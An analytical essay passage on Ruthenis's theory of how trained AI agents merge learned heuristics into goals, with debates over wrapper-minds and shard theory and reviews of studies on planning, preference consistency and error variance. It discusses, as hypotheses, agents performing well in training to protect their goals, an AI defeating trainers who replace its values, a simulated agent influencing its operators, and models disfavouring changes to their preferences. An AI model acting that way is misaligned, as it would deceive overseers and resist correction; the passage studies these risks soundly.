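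His new explanation was that people think about the world at several levels. Someone who loves Alice and Bob and starts to think about whole countries has to translate that love into a goal that applies to countries, such as a stronger economy. The translated goal saves effort, but it is only a means. An ideal agent would never forget this, but the more time humans spend thinking at the higher level, the more they come to care about the abstract goal for its own sake.

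This contradicts the premise that a merged goal displaces the values behind it. In the 2022 account, the vain man's indifference to his cars was an ordinary result of merging. On the 2023 account, someone who loved the cars for their own sake would keep loving them, and an AI that valued humans would use its abstract goals to help them. The 2023 account also undercuts the idea of freezing the merge, because there would be no separate drive for trainers to weaken.

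Ngo thought Ruthenis was too quick to assume that the original values would survive, because better understanding often changes what the original concepts mean, as Darwin changed what it means for an organism to fit its environment. Ngo imagined someone who wants a particular gear to keep turning. If the gear constantly loses atoms and gains new ones, it becomes unclear what counts as the same gear, and it is simpler to care about whichever gear moves the piston. Ruthenis said a person who switched in this way would be learning what they had valued all along, which is possible only because people can't inspect their values directly. He also doubted that a preference for simplicity would usually be strong enough to overrule other values, since the simplest option is to have no values at all.

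Ruthenis's answer about the gear reopens the problem of the vain man. The toy agent can't inspect its heuristics directly either, so it might "discover" that it had only ever valued humans as an example of something else. Even if the AI regarded this as self-knowledge, humans would be no safer. They could also lose out if its concept of a human changed, or if stronger values always overrode its concern for them, since Ruthenis suggests that an agent might delete a value that is always overridden. He also attributes drift in human values to people never ceasing to learn values, so an AI that keeps learning while in use might drift too.

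The 2023 account still weakens the original argument a good deal, because older values are no longer at risk in every merger, as they were in the 2022 account. Something has to go wrong first, such as a bad guess, a confused concept or a lapse of memory. Ruthenis's later model therefore gives much less reason to expect that an AI with a strong and accurate value for humans would trade them away.

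### Removing the values instead

Ruthenis's preferred plan in *Value Formation* avoids the problem by removing the learned values before the AI can merge them. Trainers would stop training as soon as the planner had formed, then work out which parts of the AI were heuristics, which were the world-model and which were the planner. They would erase the heuristics and accept the loss of knowledge, which greedy training would never do. Then they would find a suitable concept in the world-model, probably corrigibility (willingness to be corrected), and make it the planner's target. The AI could relearn its lost skills in pursuit of that target.

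The timing would have to be precise. If the trainers waited until the AI had finished merging its values and then tried to replace the result, Ruthenis expects it would already be superintelligent and would defeat them. It may also be hard to erase only the values, since on his account every heuristic is both an early form of a value and a piece of knowledge. The planner may need some of what the trainers erase to set itself new tasks, a problem he mentions but hadn't assessed. The result would also be a deliberately built wrapper-mind, which he says elsewhere has to be aimed with "impossible precision". The plan therefore avoids unpredictable merging only if people can identify corrigibility exactly.

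In a later essay, Ruthenis argued that being able to read and edit an AI's world-model would be enough for alignment, even if its plans and values remained opaque. He relied on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world favours certain concepts, so that different minds end up with similar ones. A commenter objected that a world-model might contain several concepts that roughly match a human one. Ruthenis accepted that this might be true of "human values" but expected corrigibility to be more definite. He also acknowledged evidence that language models of the time did not keep their knowledge in one place. After researchers edited a model to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower fitted the change, but it didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome.

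By September 2025 his plan no longer involved building an agent. *Research Agenda* proposes building a powerful world-model with no planner or values attached, partly to avoid "the instability of value reflection", which he was still very sceptical of tackling directly. Evidently his 2023 change of mind about merging had not made him optimistic. People would use the world-model to find, for example, ways to enhance human intelligence or to solve alignment itself. He hoped to have it in three to five years. In March 2026 his LessWrong profile still described him as working on this, and the newest post it listed was the fourth part of the series, from 26 September 2025.

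Ruthenis's method is compression. He expects the shortest full description of a large, varied body of data to be organised into the same kinds of parts and wholes that people use to understand the world. If length is measured in a language that people can read, such as Python, including an opaque neural network would make the description much longer, because every parameter would have to be written out. A learner would also need to recognise familiar concepts in new material. But to learn concepts it must first sort the data into suitable examples, which requires already knowing some concepts. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to solve this circular problem.

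One commenter thought the project would require a revolution in program induction, the field of inferring programs from data, and couldn't see what advantage Ruthenis had over the people already working in it. Another doubted that a good world-model is possible without an agent, because someone could learn endless facts about even the wrinkles in shirts, and a learner has to want something to know what is worth studying. Ruthenis answered that people could choose the data and, once they understood the model, supply the purpose themselves. A third pointed out that someone else could attach a planner to the finished model. Ruthenis proposed sharing the dangerous parts only with people who understand the risk and can keep a secret.

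Agents could also enter the model through the data. Agents cause much of what happens in the world, so an accurate model has to represent them, and a commenter warned that a simulated agent might realise it was simulated and try to influence the people running the model. The commenter said that ruling this out with any certainty would require solving value alignment after all. Ruthenis agreed that this was one of the main ways the project could fail. He suggested leaving agents out of the data where possible, since a model of physics and biology might be enough for work on human intelligence. The commenter agreed that this would be safer but noted that even data on physics and biology comes from a world that agents have shaped.

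## How a trained agent would generalize

In Ruthenis's model, an agent that has merged its goals will, in unfamiliar situations, pursue the purpose it has inferred for its training behaviour, and drop the behaviour if the two conflict. How it acts outside training therefore depends on whether it learned to look for purposes and which ones it found.

### One society or many

The comments on *Value Formation* discuss a learner that is meant to make people happy. Suppose it is trained only in a society with a rule against shaking people awake. It learns only the rule, so elsewhere it would still refuse to shake anyone awake, including people who don't mind. If training had instead moved it between many societies, it would be in the habit of asking what norms are for. In a new society, it could then find out what pleases people and work out new rules, without waiting for training to correct the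 old ones.

Varied training doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the right purpose. Ruthenis expects correction to stop again once the inferred purpose scores well in all the training societies, and he says it may be quite far from the intended one. To take an invented case, a learner that concluded norms exist to prevent complaints would do well where unhappy people complain but badly where they are afraid to. A footnote in *Value Formation* suggests that once an agent's goal agrees with reward in, say, 95% of cases, further training will mostly make the agent better at pursuing that goal and will rarely correct the goal itself. Later, an agent that understands its situation may perform well in training to protect its goal.

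### Why the end point is hard to foresee

In Ruthenis's model, an agent's final values depend on its original heuristics, the real structure of its environment, the data it encounters, and the exact order in which it interprets heuristics and merges goals. Ruthenis considers whether a habit of folding blankets is a value or just a skill. He concludes, a little reluctantly, that every heuristic is both, though this one is too weak to have much influence. An agent may also adopt a ready-made answer from a religion or an ideology instead of working out its own values, in which case its final values may have little to do with its original heuristics. Ruthenis thinks all this might make the outcome impossible to predict.

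The order of events matters in Ruthenis's spider example. The two likings and the fear start out equally strong, say with a strength of 1 each. A merged goal is about as strong as its parts combined, so someone who merges the likings into "I like spiders" before meeting many real ones has a goal with a strength of about 2. After the move abroad, that goal outweighs the fear by about 2 to 1.

Addition can't be the whole explanation, because two likings and one fear add up to 2 against 1 whatever order they arise in. The early merger changes where the likings apply. Enjoying pictures of spiders or their biology is no reason to stay in a room with one, but the merged value, "I like spiders", is. If the fear had been active from the start, it would have been evidence against such a broad conclusion, and the person would probably have drawn a narrower one.

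Ruthenis conjectures that the order in which a model merges its goals matters less if its weights stay fixed after training, because a merged goal then exists only in the model's thoughts and the model can always go back to its original heuristics. People often can't go back. When a person lives by a merged goal for a while, rewards strengthen that goal and stop strengthening the ones it came from, which may fade. Ruthenis infers that the model's final values would depend only on its weights and world-model, and that a superintelligent model would eventually correct any early mistakes.

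This seems too strong. The model builds its world-model from data, and it learns about its heuristics by seeing how they respond to particular situations, so what it encounters could still affect its conclusions. And even if order made no difference, the result wouldn't be what the trainers rewarded, because the heuristics were only proxies for that.

### The dispute over wrapper-minds

Ruthenis had argued that greedy training would almost never aim an agent's planner at reward. His *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, from December 2022, makes the seemingly opposite claim that training pushes agents towards pursuing only reward, even if few of them fully reach that point.

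The argument relies on training the agent in diverse environments. Any fixed set of heuristics pursues some proxy for reward, and if the environments vary enough, the proxy and reward will diverge in at least one of them. Only an agent that aims at reward itself will do well in all of them. Some environments will also have so few resources that an agent fails if it spends any on other goals, so training will gradually remove those goals.

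A commenter replied that this is close to a tautology, because if an agent came out of training wanting something else, Ruthenis could always say that the training hadn't been diverse enough. Ruthenis more or less accepted this, but said that real training approximates the ideal case, so real agents should approximate the ideal result. The commenter saw no reason to treat that case as the ideal, since an agent can keep training from changing it even if it doesn't pursue reward. For example, if someone retrained an expert chess program and rewarded it only for sending its king out in front of enemy pawns, the program's existing skill would keep it away from such positions, so it would never earn the reward or learn to seek it.

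The same commenter thought Ruthenis had confused how an agent decides with what it wants. A wrapper-mind might want something that only correlated with reward in training, and if it were clever enough it would score as well as one that wanted reward. An agent could also act in ways that get reward in every training environment without having a single fixed goal. Animals eat, flee from predators and look after their young, all of which helps spread their genes, but an animal that somehow learned it could clone itself would feel no urge to do it.

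Ruthenis then shifted his case to autonomy. An agent that meets more situations than it can store habits for needs a way to form new habits, and he thinks training improves this ability only when the agent uses it to earn reward. He and the commenter argued about a boat-racing agent that comes to like steering in artful circles. Ruthenis expected that it would never get better at circling, because only winning brings reinforcement. The commenter answered that general problem-solving is useful for any goal, so an agent that gets better at winning races also gets better at pursuing whatever else it wants. The commenter also expected that any agent capable enough to matter would learn from its own predictions and from partial progress, not just from a final score.

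Ruthenis conceded that he hadn't considered such training when he wrote the essay. He said he would have to rethink his model, probably in favour of shard theory, if an agent could learn, fairly early in training, to keep improving at things that training doesn't reward. He left open whether the habit-producing machinery would be a fixed wrapper or something that a collection of shards does together. This leaves a much weaker claim than the essay began with, that varied training tends to give agents goals that are closer stand-ins for reward. That claim fits his earlier account and could be true even if the agent isn't a wrapper-mind.

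Turner's position on structure is also closer to Ruthenis's than the argument suggests. When another researcher later asked him whether an agent made of shards would eventually turn into something like a utility maximiser, he agreed that many would. His example was an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. If daydreams about dogs keep interrupting its work, it ends up with fewer of both, so both shards have a reason to settle on a consistent way of deciding. But the shards choose the utility function, and they would reject one if they could foresee that it led somewhere absurd, such as a universe tiled with tiny dog-like and diamond-like objects.

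The researcher asked what would happen if the shards made a mistake, or if competition forced them to choose before they were ready. The function they chose might also suit the AI's shards and still be bad for people. Turner and Ruthenis can therefore agree that a capable agent becomes consistent while disagreeing about how much of what it first cared about remains.

### Planning and consistent preferences in trained networks

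In early experiments on shard theory, Turner and others (2023) studied small networks that had learned to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the top-right part. In new mazes, the networks sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Enlarging the area where cheese could appear in training didn't entirely remove the tendency to head for the corner. This fits the idea of several context-dependent influences, and is mild evidence against the hope that varied training leaves a network with a single clean goal. But Turner thought networks of this design were very poorly suited to search, so the results are weak evidence about what a planner would do with such influences.

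*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides better evidence about planners. It studies a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, without an explicit model of the game to search. The researchers looked inside the network for concepts useful for planning and found that it used them to build plans step by step before acting. When they altered these internal plans, the network's behaviour changed as it should if it was following them.

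The Sokoban result supports Ruthenis's assumption that ordinary training can produce a planner. It doesn't show that training produces the general-purpose planner he describes, because Sokoban has only one kind of goal and the researchers changed the agent's plans, not its goal. It also doesn't settle his argument with Turner about whether a planner is separate from the heuristics or made out of them.

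An agent that had merged its goals ought to have consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for this. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made the models choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each outcome that would best reproduce the choices:

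$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}, \qquad p = \Phi(d)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a model prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$, and $d$ is the gap between their average utilities, scaled by how much the utilities vary. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so $\Phi(d)$ is one half when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as the average for $x$ rises further above the average for $y$. If some set of utilities reproduces the choices well, the model behaves as though it had a single ranking of outcomes.

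The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C and C to A), compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

These results concern the end state that Ruthenis expects, but they don't show how the models reached it. A consistent ranking could come from weighing hundreds of separate values against one another, without any of them having merged. The study also compares different models, whereas a test of merging would have to follow one model as it reflects. The consistency may instead come from the text that the models learned from. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data explains why larger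 models have similar utilities.

One of their examples bears on the earlier step, in which an agent works out what its heuristics are for. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring one country's people if asked outright. So a model can apparently have consistent preferences that it hasn't made explicit to itself, or at least doesn't report. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This is some reason to think an agent might object to a merger that discards its values, although the study measured only stated choices and doesn't show any model resisting a change.

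### Errors that vary from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Their measure is the share of the total error that comes from variance, with both parts summed over all the questions:

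$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk, this share rose as models reasoned for longer. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because on science questions the share was also higher in a model's longer attempts at a question than in its shorter attempts at the same one, even though accuracy was about equal. Coding tasks showed the same pattern. The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

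Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This result fits slightly poorly with Ruthenis's toy agent, because that agent's planner makes mistakes only when its world-model is wrong.

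Critics objected to the word "incoherence", which was originally the measure's full name. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would make almost no errors, but it would count as extremely incoherent because variance would account for more than 99.9% of them. RobertM also pointed out that coherence stayed level or rose with size in most of the experiments. In a reply, the research team agreed that the name had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. Another critic, in *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepted the finding about longer reasoning but argued that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

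The measure is hard to apply to value compilation because it compares a model's answers with the correct answer, not with the model's own goals. The vain man might buy a yacht on one run and champagne on the next, and his purchases would look scattered even though they all served his status. High variance could therefore come from an agent with no stable goal or from one with many ways of reaching the same goal.

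The study is more relevant to the conjecture about frozen weights. When Hägele and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer on nearly every attempt. Across such questions, the answers varied more when the reasoning was longer. Merging values would presumably take a lot of reasoning. If a model's conclusions about its values vary in the same way, the same frozen model could arrive at different merged goals on different runs, so its weights and world-model wouldn't determine the result. Combining several attempts might reduce the problem. With OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging twice as many answers to a science question roughly halved the variance.

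None of these studies observes merging itself. To observe it, experimenters would have to start with an agent whose habits they already understood, let it reason about those habits while its weights stayed fixed, and then put it in a situation where its old targets and the purpose it had inferred called for different actions. The earlier example, in which $z$ changes from $x + y$ to $x + 2y$, creates such a situation. An agent that keeps $x$ at 3 and $y$ at 2 is still following its original goals, while one that abandons either target to hold $z$ at 5 may have merged those goals. The experimenters would also have to make sure that training hadn't already taught the agent to control $z$.
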